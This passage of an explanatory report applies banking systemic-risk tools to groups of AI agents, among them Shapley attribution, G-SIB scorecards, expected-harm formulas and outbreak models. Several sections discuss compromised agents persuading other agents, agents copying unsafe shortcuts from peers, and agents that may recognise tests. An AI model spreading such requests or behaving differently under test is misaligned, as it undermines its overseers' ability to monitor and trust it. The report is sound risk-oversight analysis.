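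In one of their examples, four banks of equal size have a joint expected shortfall of 18.4 cents per dollar of the system's debts. Bank C is the most likely to fail but is barely exposed to the banks' shared risk. Bank D is the least likely to fail but is the most exposed to it. Removing D lowers the total to 15.3 cents, while removing C lowers it only to 17.6. D's Shapley share is 27% and C's is 20%. Euler allocation, which uses each bank's average loss in the system's worst cases, gives C a slightly larger share than D, 26% against 25%, because C so often fails alone.

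Tarashev and colleagues conclude that average losses in the worst cases are right for setting insurance premiums, and that Shapley shares are right for limiting how much risk each bank creates. They also show that the average-loss method can be very unstable when the risk measure is value at risk. In their example, a system consists of five small banks, each making up 7% of it, and five large banks, each making up 13%. Creditors lose 55% of what a failed bank owes them. The system's value at risk is 14.3 cents per dollar, exactly the loss when two large banks fail, so the method assigns 100% of the risk to the large banks. If the banks' fortunes are more strongly correlated, value at risk rises to 15.4 cents, exactly the loss when four small banks fail, and the method assigns 100% of the risk to the small banks. The small banks' Shapley share changes much less, from 34% to 28%.

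A bank's share of the risk also depends on how many banks the rest of the system is divided among. In a third example, three big banks together hold 40% of the system and small banks hold the rest. When the number of small banks rises from five to 25, with their total size unchanged, the big banks' share of the risk rises from 43% to 68%, although the big banks themselves have not changed. The system's expected shortfall hardly changes, falling from 9.8 to 9.2 cents. Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio (2016), in *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value*, prove that a bank's importance rises more than in proportion to its size, all else equal.

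Setting capital requirements to equalise banks' Shapley shares can reduce the capital needed to keep the system's risk at a chosen level. In an example where banks differed only in their exposure to the shared risk, this took capital equal to 3.8% of assets, compared with 4% under a uniform requirement. But when the more exposed banks were also smaller, equalising the shares took more capital than the uniform rule, 4.6% compared with 4.4%.

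These examples leave out lending between banks, so a bank's own losses are the same whichever other banks are in the group. With contagion, those losses would depend on which other banks were present, and each group would need its own simulation. Thirty members can form more than a billion groups. A common shortcut is to randomly sample the orders in which members join the group, but 1,000 orders of 30 agents would still take about 30,000 test runs, and more if runs were repeated because agents behave differently each time.

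Losses can also be harmless below some threshold and disastrous above it. In *Using Shapley’s asymmetric power index to measure banks’ contributions to systemic risk*, Garratt, Webber and Willison use a generalisation of the Shapley value to find which banks are responsible for pushing the system's losses past such a threshold. The same idea could apply to the reviewers in the hospital-supply example, who can handle 300 doubtful orders an hour but not 1,000.

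### Scoring banks by indicators

In practice, supervisors set surcharges for the world's largest banks with a scorecard. It needs no market prices and no model of how losses spread. The Basel Committee's method, as Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, describe it, gives equal weight to five categories:

- **Size:** the bank's total exposures.
- **Interconnectedness:** what it owes other financial firms, what they owe it, and the securities it has issued.
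- **Substitutability:** how much customers rely on it for services such as payments and safekeeping of assets.
- **Complexity:** its privately traded derivatives, its trading securities and the assets that are hardest to value.
- **Cross-border activity:** its claims and debts in other countries.

The categories contain 13 indicators. For each one, a bank's score is its share of the total, which the Committee bases on 75 of the largest banks. A bank with 2% of the total on every indicator scores 200 points, since a point is a hundredth of a percent. A score of 130 or more makes it a global systemically important bank, or G-SIB. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, published the latest list on November 25, 2026. The last column comes from 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese business news report:

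| Score | Extra capital (% of risk-weighted assets) | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

The 29 banks are the same as in 2025. *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026) reports that BNP Paribas's surcharge will rise to 2% and that of the Japanese bank MUFG will fall to 1%.

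Each score measures a bank's share of a total, so if every bank doubled its derivatives, no score would change, although the system might be much more dangerous. The United States therefore also uses a version with fixed multipliers, under which all banks' scores can rise together. None of the 13 indicators measures common exposure, so two banks with identical scores could hold the same mortgages or completely different ones.

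### Shrinking for the reporting date

Banks know the reporting date in advance, and many of the figures are for that single day. Suppose a bank with a score of 235 has 6% of the world's privately traded derivatives, an indicator that counts for a fifteenth of the score. If it cuts them by a quarter at the end of December and rebuilds them in January, its reported share falls to about 4.5% and its score drops by about 10 points, which takes it below the 230 threshold. Its capital requirement then falls by half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets, or $5 billion if it has $1 trillion of them.

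Naylor and colleagues tested whether banks do this, using confidential quarterly data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared banks close to a threshold with banks further away. The two groups behaved similarly until regulators began phasing in the surcharges in 2016. Afterwards, banks near a threshold cut their year-end derivatives much more. Naylor and colleagues estimate that the scoring system causes about half of the year-end drop, or €30 trillion, about 5% of the world total. That is the face value of the contracts, which is far larger than the amount banks could lose on them. The evidence was weaker for repos, a form of short-term secured lending.

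The practice affects which banks are designated as G-SIBs. Naylor and colleagues cite research on EU banks which found that, from 2014 to 2020, year-end reductions lowered capital requirements for up to 13 banks and allowed three of them to avoid G-SIB status altogether. *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, by the Financial Services Forum, the industry group for the largest US banks, finds no clear case for systematic window-dressing in US data from 2018 to 2023. However, those data start after the surcharges took effect, so they can't be used for the before-and-after comparison on which Naylor and colleagues' finding rests.

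Regulators are now changing the rules. The Basel Committee (2026) published final measures against window-dressing on October 16 and opened a consultation on the scoring method. The Federal Reserve's March proposal, *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), would replace several year-end figures with averages and make the surcharge rise in smaller steps, so that crossing a threshold matters less. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its surcharge rules on December 1.

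### What counts as one agent

A bank is a legal entity with owners and accounts. The US surcharge applies to the holding company at the top of a banking group, so a bank can't reduce its score by moving assets between subsidiaries. For AI agents, the unit assigned a share of the total could be a single running copy, an agent product, the company that deploys it or the developer of the underlying model.

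The choice can greatly change the shares. Suppose A's owner starts a second copy of A with the same permissions, and either copy would pay all the invoices if the other stopped. The loss is still 12. Under the remove-one rule, each copy of A now gets zero, while B and C still get 6 each. A therefore appears harmless, although it was the agent most worth removing before it was copied. Copying A also distorts the Shapley value, but less. The two copies get 2 each, so A's combined share falls from 6 to 4, and B and C each rise from 3 to 4. With ten copies, A's combined share is about 1.1.

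Counting all the copies as one member restores the original shares, but only until the owner gives the copies different names or slightly different instructions. It is even simpler for the owner to delete A after the fraud and start a replacement with a clean record and the same lack of checks.

Adding a member also changes the shares, even though the loss stays the same. If A pays fake invoices because of a flaw in its foundation model, we can count the model as a fourth member and define "removing" it as replacing it with a model that lacks the flaw. The Shapley shares are then 4 for the model, 4 for A, and 2 each for B and C.

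No single unit works for every purpose:

| Unit | What it is useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Running copy | Finding where a task went wrong | It may exist for only a few minutes |
| Agent product | Repairing a faulty design | Its danger depends on the permissions each customer gives it |
| Deploying company | Charging for harm and limiting permissions | It may not know about flaws in the model |
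| Model developer | Finding faults that many agents share | It may not control what the agents can do |

A company has to pay any charge, since an agent has no money of its own and its owner can delete it. The deploying company is usually a better choice than the developer, because it decides what its agents can do. But when many companies' agents share a flaw, only the developer can correct it for all of them.

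### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Researchers have begun to automate the narrower task of finding which agent in a team caused a failure. They usually give an AI model the log of a failed task and ask it to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Who&When*, a widely used collection, contains 184 such failures by teams of agents that answered research questions and browsed the web. Experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step in each one.

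Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic on part of this collection. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built a second collection of 220 failures that also records what each agent was given, so they could test how much the missing information matters:

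| Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, short logs (about 9 steps) | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Zheng and colleagues, long logs (about 29 steps) | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records but no correct answer to the task | 59% | 26% |

The last row is the closest to real use, since an operator often doesn't know the right answer. Being able to rerun the task from a suspected step raised step accuracy on full records only from 30% to 33%. Zheng and colleagues' results for long logs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests they tested only 28 long logs, so small differences between models mean little. They didn't test today's strongest models. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) improves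 step accuracy by modelling how errors travel from one agent to the next, but it also finds that every method is much worse at identifying the faulty step than the faulty agent.

Zheng and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity may contain information about the failing step that its answers leave out. They trained simple classifiers to identify that step from the internal activity of small open models. For a model with seven billion parameters, the classifier was right on 48% of the short logs, compared with 14% for the best method of asking the model directly.

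Attributing a failure is difficult partly because it may have no single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labeled 289 logs differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another thinks that writing code was a reasonable start. The paper argues that models do much better at identifying the failing step when the test accepts any answer that an expert would defend.

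Even when the facts are clear, someone has to choose a rule for assigning blame. Chen and colleagues blame the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and the agent responsible for checking it misses the error, they blame the checker. In the invoice example, whether A is to blame would depend on whether checking was A's job. Computing a Shapley value doesn't require such a rule, but it does require knowing what would have happened without each agent.

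*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) sorts methods for attributing failures into four families, which rely on patterns across many runs, a model's reasoning about the log, specially trained models, or intervention. FAMAS, a pattern-based method, ranks agents by how often they appear in failed runs compared with successful ones. Much like ΔCoVaR, this shows an association but not a cause. DoVer, an intervention-based method, changes something partway through the task and checks whether the failure disappears. This is close to the remove-one rule and will also miss cases where either of two agents alone would have caused the failure.

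The best methods identify the wrong agent in about a third of cases, so engineers can use the results to decide where to look first, but the results are a poor basis for fines. The tests cover task failures in small teams with full logs available, and harm that passes between several companies' agents would be harder to trace.

### Identifiers for agents

Tracing harm across companies requires a way to tell whose agent did what. Banking had a similar problem in 2008, when supervisors struggled to work out which firms had dealings with Lehman Brothers' many subsidiaries. Regulators responded by creating the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for each company that takes part in financial transactions, linked to records of which company owns which.

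Researchers have proposed identifiers for AI agents too, so that anyone who deals with an agent can see what system it is and who is responsible for it. Because agents can be copied and deleted, an identifier would have to link each running copy to its product, its model version and the company that deployed it. An investigator could then group the same log by copy, product, model version or company. The link to the company also has to remain after the agent is deleted, because otherwise the owner could register each replacement as an unrelated agent.

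Identifiers alone would not divide responsibility. They also depend on cooperation, since an attacker has no reason to label an agent honestly. But a payment system could reject requests from agents without a valid identifier, the way many financial firms refuse to trade with a company that has no identifying code.

### Which bank indicators could work for agents

A scorecard is attractive for agents for the same reason as for banks, since it doesn't require a simulation of every possible group. Four of the five categories have a reasonable counterpart:

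| Bank category | Closest counterpart for a company's agents | Can somebody measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The most they can spend, and how many people's records they can reach | Yes, from their permissions, but in separate units |
| Interconnectedness | How many other companies' agents act on their messages | Partly, since the sender may not know who acts |
| Substitutability | How long customers would wait for a replacement | Yes, by switching the agents off in a test |
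| Complexity | How many of their actions nobody can easily check | Poorly, because it depends on who is checking |
| Cross-border activity | What they can do in other organisations' systems | Yes, from access records |

The number of running copies would be a poor measure of size. A thousand copies that share a $500 spending limit can lose less money than one agent with a $1 million limit. A scorecard for agents should also include the number of agents that depend on the same foundation model, tool or login system, a measure the bank version lacks.

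These figures would be hard to turn into market shares, because nobody has a worldwide total for agents like the one that the large banks' reports provide. Fixed multipliers, as in the US version, avoid the need for a total, but somebody would still have to choose them. Equal weights for the categories would be only a convention.

Window-dressing would be much easier for operators of agents than for banks. An operator could shut down most of its agents a minute before a reporting deadline and restart them a minute later, at almost no cost. Reporting an average would prevent this but hide short bursts. A company that ran 1,000 extra copies for one hour a year would add only about 0.1 copies to its annual average, even if the harm occurred during that hour. A useful report would therefore give both the average and the highest level reached during the year, taken from continuous logs.

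## Formal models that apply financial risk theory to groups of agents

A scorecard that ranks companies' agents does not estimate how much harm those agents might do together. Nagaraj and Lee try to derive such estimates by extending the formula that banks use for loan losses to whole groups of agents. They wrote in a personal capacity, not on behalf of the Federal Reserve, and their August 2026 text is preliminary. All their numbers are illustrative and none come from real agents, so the formulas and their conditions matter more than the figures.

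### Expected harm from one agent

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the money they would then lose, and the amount outstanding. A $100,000 loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss after default has an expected loss of $800. Nagaraj and Lee propose a version for agents:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

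The probability of a harmful action depends on how many steps the agent takes before a person checks its work. If the chance is h at each step, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Severity is the damage that remains after people have detected and repaired what they can. Reach is the number of accounts, records or systems the action can affect.

Suppose an agent takes ten steps between checks, with a 1% chance of a harmful action at each. The chance of at least one harmful action is 9.6%. Harmful actions cost $1,000 per account, but the owner detects 80% of them in time and can reverse 75% of those, so the average cost is $400 per account. If the agent can reach 50 accounts, the expected harm is 0.096 × $400 × 50, or about $1,900.

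Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, doubling the number of steps less than doubles the probability of harm, although they write that it more than doubles it. If each step has a 1% chance of harm, the probability is 9.6% for ten steps and 18.2% for twenty, and 63.4% for a hundred and 86.6% for two hundred. The expected number of harmful actions, h × T, where h is the chance per step and T is the number of steps, doubles. It would more than double if the chance per step increased as the agent went on, for example because the agent built on its earlier mistakes, but the formula holds that chance constant.

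The product also counts an agent that takes three harmful actions as if it had taken one. Nagaraj and Lee work out the correction in a later chapter. If an agent averages one harmful action per period, its expected harm is 1.58 times what the product gives.

Multiplying the averages of the three factors causes a bigger error, because the factors tend to get worse together. An attacker who tricks an agent makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from the people who might reverse them, and may use permissions the agent normally doesn't use. Bankers call this wrong-way risk. In a simulation of 500,000 sessions, 3% of them under attack, multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775. Attacked sessions made up 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

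### What carries over from bank supervision

Banks already have procedures for managing faulty models, such as the ones that decide who gets a loan. Nagaraj and Lee go through these procedures and the main tools of capital regulation, and judge which would work for agents. These are the main entries:

| Banking practice | Counterpart for agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate roles for the business, an independent risk team and auditors | The same roles | Yes |
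| Inventory of models | Register of agents, graded by autonomy, reversibility and reach | Yes |
| Review of a model's design | Review of an agent's design and safeguards | Yes |
| Challenge by independent experts | Testers who attack the agent | Partly, because real attackers adapt |
| Ongoing monitoring | Activity logs and checks for changes to the foundation model | Partly, because agents may recognise tests |
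| Expected-loss formula | Expected-harm formula | In structure, but the factors worsen together |
| Reverse stress test | Search for what would cause a catastrophe | Yes, and it matters more |
| Diversification | Use of many agents | No, if they share a model |
| Capital | Safeguards | No |

Even some of the "yes" entries are open to dispute. *Recursive Governance* (2026) argues that a model inventory works when a bank knows a model's inputs, calculations and outputs at registration. An agent can call outside tools, delegate work to other agents and respond differently to the same prompt. Nagaraj and Lee would repeat the checks whenever the foundation model changes, which partly answers the objection. But an agent's reach can also change between updates, for example when an agent it delegates to gains access to a payment system. A register is still worth having, but it would be much harder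 to keep accurate than one for a bank's loan models.

Nagaraj and Lee take the template from guidance that US regulators issued in 2011. According to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the regulators replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026, and left generative and agentic AI out of the new version because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The table is therefore only a proposal for what supervisors could ask of banks that use agents.

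### Why capital has no equivalent

Nagaraj and Lee find no counterpart for capital, partly because harm from agents has no common unit. In a single session, an agent might leak passwords, pay the wrong supplier and break a privacy rule. They argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between these harms, and that choosing one anyway would only hide a value judgement in a constant.

Another reason is that a dollar of capital covers a dollar of any loss, while safeguards aren't interchangeable. An hour of a reviewer's time can't restore a deleted database, and a backup can't stop an agent from sending a false statement to a customer. Each added unit of a safeguard can also help less than the one before. In one simulation, extra review capacity reduced the 99% value at risk by $4,056 per unit when there was almost no capacity, but by only $589 per unit when there was already plenty.

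Some harm, like the leak of medical records in the first section, also can't be undone. Better measurement might solve the problem of units, but it would not make this harm reversible.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) aims to translate an agent's behaviour and its customers' exposure into the loss figures that an insurance contract needs. If that succeeds, a company could hold ordinary capital against claims over its agents. This would keep the company solvent and compensate the people its agents harm, but it would not prevent the harm. The argument that capital has no equivalent in networks of agents is therefore strong if the goal is to limit harm, but much weaker if the goal is to ensure that somebody can pay for it.

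### A set of acceptable safeguards

A bank's risk measure can give a single answer, such as $6 million of capital. Since safeguards are not interchangeable, Nagaraj and Lee use a set-valued measure, whose answer is a list of possibilities:

risk measure = every combination of safeguards that keeps the remaining harm within the limits

The limits are a maximum expected shortfall for each type of harm and a maximum probability of an irreversible catastrophe. A more dangerous agent has fewer acceptable combinations, and a dangerous enough one has none. A capital figure can't show that no combination is acceptable, because any finite amount implies that enough money would solve the problem.

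In the first simulation, the owner could choose zero to three units each of review and reversibility (the ability to reverse mistakes). About 53% of the combinations were acceptable, or 38% if attacks were 50% stronger. No combination with less than about one unit of review was acceptable, even with the most reversibility.

That version limited financial losses by their value at risk. When Nagaraj and Lee switched to expected shortfall with the same $2,500 limit, no combination was acceptable because of a small number of irreversible transfers, typically of about $80,000 each. Enough review made these transfers too rare to affect the value at risk, like Bank B's $60 million loss in the first section, but they still dominated the average of the worst cases.

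A short calculation can show in advance that review and reversal will not be enough. Suppose an irreversible transfer costs at least $50,000 and happens in 0.59% of sessions. Averaged over the worst 1% of sessions, these transfers alone cost at least 50,000 × 0.59 = $29,500, far above the limit. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the agent can meet the limit only if it is unable to make such transfers.

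This conclusion assumes that reviewers never stop an irreversible action in time. If they stopped 95% of the transfers in time, the minimum would drop to $1,475, and the calculation would no longer rule out relying on review. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge the assumption and say that each system's designers would have to defend it.

The dispute is partly about words. Nagaraj and Lee, in their example of agents that assess patients, count compulsory human approval as prevention because the agent can't complete the decision alone. Most people would call that review. If "review" covers only checks made after the action, it can't prevent an irreversible one. The practical lesson is to check before the agent acts, but a compulsory approval step would not help if overloaded reviewers, like those in the hospital-supply example, approved orders without reading them.

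### Activated exposure and available containment

For harm that somebody can reverse, Nagaraj and Lee adapt an index that compares the cash a bank's creditors could demand in a crisis with the cash the bank could raise. Their version compares the harm an agent could do with the harm its safeguards could stop or undo (containment):

mismatch = (activation × reach) − (effectiveness × containment)

Suppose an agent has a normal reach of $1 million, and its safeguards can stop or reverse up to $1.5 million of harm. In calm conditions it uses 30% of its reach and the safeguards work fully, so the mismatch is 0.3 − 1.5 = −$1.2 million. Under stress, the agent starts using dormant permissions and activation rises to 2.2 times its normal reach, while overloaded reviewers reduce the safeguards' effectiveness to 40%. The mismatch is now 2.2 − 0.6 = +$1.6 million, so the safeguards are no longer sufficient,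 even though nobody has changed them or the agent. The index subtracts containment only from harm of the same type, so good financial controls can't offset weak privacy controls.

The index is less reliable for a group, because Nagaraj and Lee add up the agents' mismatches. If Agent A has a mismatch of −$1.2 million and Agent B has one of +$1 million, the total is −$0.2 million and the pair looks safe. But a reviewer who checks only A's work can't help with B's. An index for agents could leave out surplus safeguards, as total SRISK leaves out firms with surplus capital.

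Adding up each agent's reach also misses anything that agents can do only together. If one agent holds a password and another can connect to the system it unlocks, neither agent's reach includes that system. The index measures danger but has no term for the agents' combined capability.

### A shock that hits every agent

The most important result for groups is that adding agents does not average out the harm from common exposure. Nagaraj and Lee divide the harm from each agent into a shock that all the agents share and ordinary harm that varies independently between agents. As the number of agents grows, the ordinary harm per agent settles at its mean because the independent variations cancel out, but the shock remains because it hits every agent at the same time.

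Suppose a fault in the shared model strikes in 1% of periods and adds 100 units of harm per agent. In 100 equally likely periods, one has average harm of 100 plus the ordinary mean, and the other 99 have only the ordinary mean. The worst 5% are the period with the shock and four others. Their average is:

(100 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 20, plus the ordinary mean

Expected harm across all 100 periods is only 1 plus the ordinary mean. In general, the tail floor is the shock's size times its probability, divided by the share of cases in the tail, plus the ordinary mean. This formula holds as long as the shock's probability is no greater than the share of cases in the tail, here 5%.

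For comparison, suppose each agent instead has its own independent 1% chance of causing 100 units of harm. Leaving out ordinary harm, the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of periods is:

| Number of agents | Independent faults | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 20 |

These figures are averages per agent, so the total harm from a shared fault grows in proportion to the number of agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that backups running on the same model have the same weakness.

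The flat 20 comes from assuming that the fault affects every agent fully. Nagaraj and Lee also simulated agents that shared a model but were only partly correlated, and calculated the reserve needed to cover recoverable financial losses at the 99% level. It was $2,245 for a single agent, $153 per agent for 256 independent agents, and $782 per agent for 256 agents on a shared model. Sharing a model therefore removed much of the diversification benefit but not all of it, contrary to their statement that such a group earns "essentially no diversification credit".

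The probability of the shock is the hardest input to estimate, because an operator may have seen only one failure of the whole group, or none. The floor is proportional to this probability, so it would be 10 at 0.5% and 40 at 2%. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend assuming a range of probabilities and seeing how the floor changes.

### Whether different models lower the floor

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that lowering the floor requires depending less on any single foundation model. In their formula, moving half the agents off the shared model halves the shock's contribution, but this assumes those agents face no comparable shock of their own. If they move to a second model, that model can have faults too.

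Suppose two models each serve half the agents, and each has an independent 1% chance of a fault. Average harm is now 50 in about two periods out of 100, instead of 100 in one. The worst five periods average (50 + 50 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 20, so the floor is unchanged. It stays there with up to five models and falls to about 11 with ten. The second model does halve the harm in the worst likely event, so the average over the worst 1% of periods falls from 100 to about 50. Whether using different models appears to help can therefore depend on how much of the tail a supervisor measures.

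Different models may not have independent faults either. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, derived a similar floor without assuming a shared model. They separate the part of each agent's action that corrects an error in the system, such as a wrong market price, from the rest. For the remaining part:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

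Here N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance for one agent, and ρ is the average correlation between agents. If ρ is 0.5, the variance for ten agents is 55% of the variance for one, and for a million agents it is still 50%. Ross and colleagues found that the correlation between pairs of models rose with the models' capability, while having the same provider made no significant difference. If that holds more widely, buying models from several companies reduces risk less than one might expect.

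Ross and colleagues also show that similarity can be useful. If agents share accurate information, they all push a wrong market price toward the correct one. Nagaraj and Lee count only the harm from similarity, so their model can't show what an operator would lose by making agents less alike.

The size of the common shock matters to insurers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that an insurer may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer, but can't easily price simultaneous losses from many customers that use the same model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes this risk as low for now, or manageable through exclusions, but predicts that it will grow quickly as businesses come to depend on a few model providers. When a policy excludes the risk, the customer bears the loss instead of the insurer.

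### When a local failure becomes an outbreak

A failure can also start with one agent and spread. Whether it keeps spreading depends on the branching ratio, the average number of other agents that one compromised agent compromises. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, this is the average number of links per agent times the chance that the failure passes along each link. If each agent shares tools or passwords with eight others, and the chance is 10%, the ratio is 0.8. One compromised agent then compromises an average of 0.8 others, which compromise 0.64 more, and so on, for an average total of five including the first.

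Agents can also persuade each other. A compromised agent may send another agent a request that looks authorised, which the second agent carries out with its own valid permissions. If each agent can message four others, and each recipient accepts such a request 10% of the time, the persuasive branching ratio is 0.4. Neither this route nor the other, with its ratio of 0.8, could sustain an outbreak alone. Their combined ratio is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, and above 1 a failure can spread through a large part of the group.

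To find how large a part, let S be the share of agents that a large outbreak compromises. An agent escapes only if no failure reaches it from a compromised agent. It has an average of 1.2 × S opportunities to be compromised in this way, and in a large random network the chance of having none is e^(−1.2S). Therefore:

S = 1 − e^(−1.2S)

The solution is about 0.31, so a large outbreak reaches about 31% of the agents. A single failure at a random agent also has about a 31% chance of starting a large outbreak. Otherwise it dies out after reaching a few agents, so an operator could see several small incidents and wrongly conclude that large ones can't happen.

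Adding the two ratios assumes that an agent compromised by either route can spread the failure by both. That is plausible if the harmful action itself spreads the failure, such as writing a malicious file to a shared folder. But an agent that another agent has merely persuaded may be able to pass on only the persuasive message. Nagaraj and Lee show that the threshold then depends on the larger ratio, not the sum, so ratios of 0.8 and 0.4 would produce no large outbreak. They recommend using the sum as a cautious upper limit.

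The random network is another strong assumption. Real agents may cluster around a few hubs, such as one that assigns tasks to all the others. Suppose 96% of agents have four links and 4% have 104. The average is still eight, but a failure that travels along a link now has a just over 50% chance of reaching a hub, which can pass it to 103 others. With the same 10% chance per link, the technical branching ratio is 5.5 instead of 0.8. Nagaraj and Lee accept that the exact threshold depends on the shape of the network, though they expect most networks to have one.

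Their two versions of segmentation also produce different results. In Chapter 2, they divide the agents into isolated groups, but each agent keeps as many links as before. With two groups and a ratio of 1.2, a large outbreak still reaches 31% of one group, or about 16% of all the agents. In Chapter 3, they cut the links between groups and don't replace them. The ratio then falls to 0.6, and large outbreaks can't happen. An operator who separates agents therefore needs to know whether they will find new partners within their group. Cutting shared passwords and tools is also not enough if agents can still message everyone, because the failure could still spread between groups through persuasion.

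Chapter 3 models incidents over time, with each one raising the chance of others. The long-run number of incidents per day is the number that start independently each day, divided by 1 minus the branching ratio. If ten start independently each day, the total is 20 a day at a ratio of 0.5, 100 at 0.9 and 200 at 0.95. An operator could treat rising totals as a warning that the ratio is near the threshold of 1, but the ratio is hardest to estimate there. Nagaraj and Lee left the 0.95 case out of their accuracy figures because the simulated totals varied too much.

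Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) independently propose an epidemic model with recovery in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. The model separates how often an agent first adopts an unsafe strategy, how readily others copy it, and how often affected agents correct themselves. An agent that almost never invents a dangerous shortcut may still follow one that another agent presents as work in progress, so preventing first cases is not enough if agents copy each other easily.

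Recovery shortens the time an agent has to mislead others. An agent that misleads 0.3 others an hour has a branching ratio of 1.2 if it takes four hours to recover, but 0.9 if it takes three. Recovered agents may be misled again, whereas in Nagaraj and Lee's outbreak model each agent is compromised at most once. Wu and colleagues have tested communication and copying separately, but have not yet demonstrated a self-sustaining outbreak.

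### Deference that rises under stress

Agents can fail together even when each runs on a different model. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, each agent partly copies its peers. For example, it may approve more doubtful payments when it sees other agents approving them:

harm from an agent = its own harm + deference × average harm from the others

Deference is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Averaged over all the agents, the equation becomes:

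average harm = average own harm / (1 − deference)

A constant level of deference multiplies harm without creating a new shared risk. If the agents' own harm averages 9 and deference is always 0.1, average harm in a large group is 10. If deference is always 0.6, average harm is 22.5 in every period. If the agents also share a model, deference multiplies the floor created by the model's faults, so deference of 0.5 would double that floor from 20 to 40.

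The result changes if agents defer more under stress, perhaps because they are short of time or unsure of their own information. Suppose deference is 0.1 in 97% of periods and 0.6 in the other 3%. The worst five of 100 periods are then three with average harm of 22.5 and two with 10:

(22.5 + 22.5 + 22.5 + 10 + 10) / 5 = 17.5

Expected harm is about 10.4. Adding agents doesn't close the gap. Running each agent on a different model doesn't either, because the agents already have no shared model.

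All the agents in the model enter the stressed state at the same moment and respond to it by the same rule, so they have a common exposure even though it isn't a foundation model. Nagaraj and Lee therefore overstate the result when they sometimes describe it as creating common risk out of "nothing shared at all". It is better evidence that model diversity is not enough to prevent systemic risk than that interaction alone creates it.

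The proposed remedy is to divide the agents into groups whose members interact only with each other and that experience stress at different times. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, using 16 such groups removed about four-fifths of the excess over expected harm, and using 64 removed about nine-tenths. But this may be impossible in the cases that matter most, since a market panic or a national power cut would put every group under stress at once.

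The claim that deference rises under stress is a conjecture. Nagaraj and Lee cite a herding experiment by Hansen and Lee in which AI agents generally followed the crowd less than people did, but they say no experiment has yet compared calm and stressed conditions. They suggest repeating the herding experiment with less time or conflicting information. If deference didn't change, the model would lose this source of joint risk.

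*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes similarity that agents start with from similarity they adopt to coordinate. Using several models addresses the first kind, but agents built on different models may still converge if they have a reason to match each other.

### Checking two estimates against each other

Bank supervisors compare bottom-up and top-down stress tests, and Nagaraj and Lee propose making the same comparison for groups of agents. The bottom-up estimate is based on each agent's reach and safeguards. The top-down estimate uses a few indicators for the whole group, such as the number of attacks, how many agents share a model, how many steps they take between human checks, and how freely they can message each other.

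Suppose two groups have identical indicators, but the bottom-up estimates of their risk are 10 and 30. The best top-down prediction is 20 for both, which is wrong by 10 each time. No formula can do better with the same indicators, so someone has to find what differs between the groups, such as a login system that only the second group's agents share. Nagaraj and Lee prove that the two estimates always agree only if the indicators contain everything that determines the bottom-up risk. In their simulation, the indicators explained 95% of the variation in risk, but adding a hidden influence reduced this to 53%.

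Disagreement between the two estimates is therefore a useful reason to investigate. Agreement is weaker evidence than Nagaraj and Lee suggest when they say it "certifies" that the indicators capture the group's risk, because the proof assumes the bottom-up estimate is correct. If both estimates leave out the same login system, they can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

Even an accurate total would not show why agents fail together. A shared fault, an outbreak and rising deference can each produce the same pattern in the logs, and Nagaraj and Lee say more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. To tell them apart, an operator would have to change something deliberately, as in the earlier test that corrupts only Agent A. The change could be to which agents can message each other or how much weight they give to one another's work.

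## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Nagaraj and Lee used illustrative numbers in their formulas. Experiments can begin to replace these with measured ones, because researchers can put the same question to dozens of models or repeat the same simulated bank run many times. The results so far give fairly good estimates of how often models make the same mistakes, but much rougher estimates of how agents react to each other.

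### How often models make the same mistake

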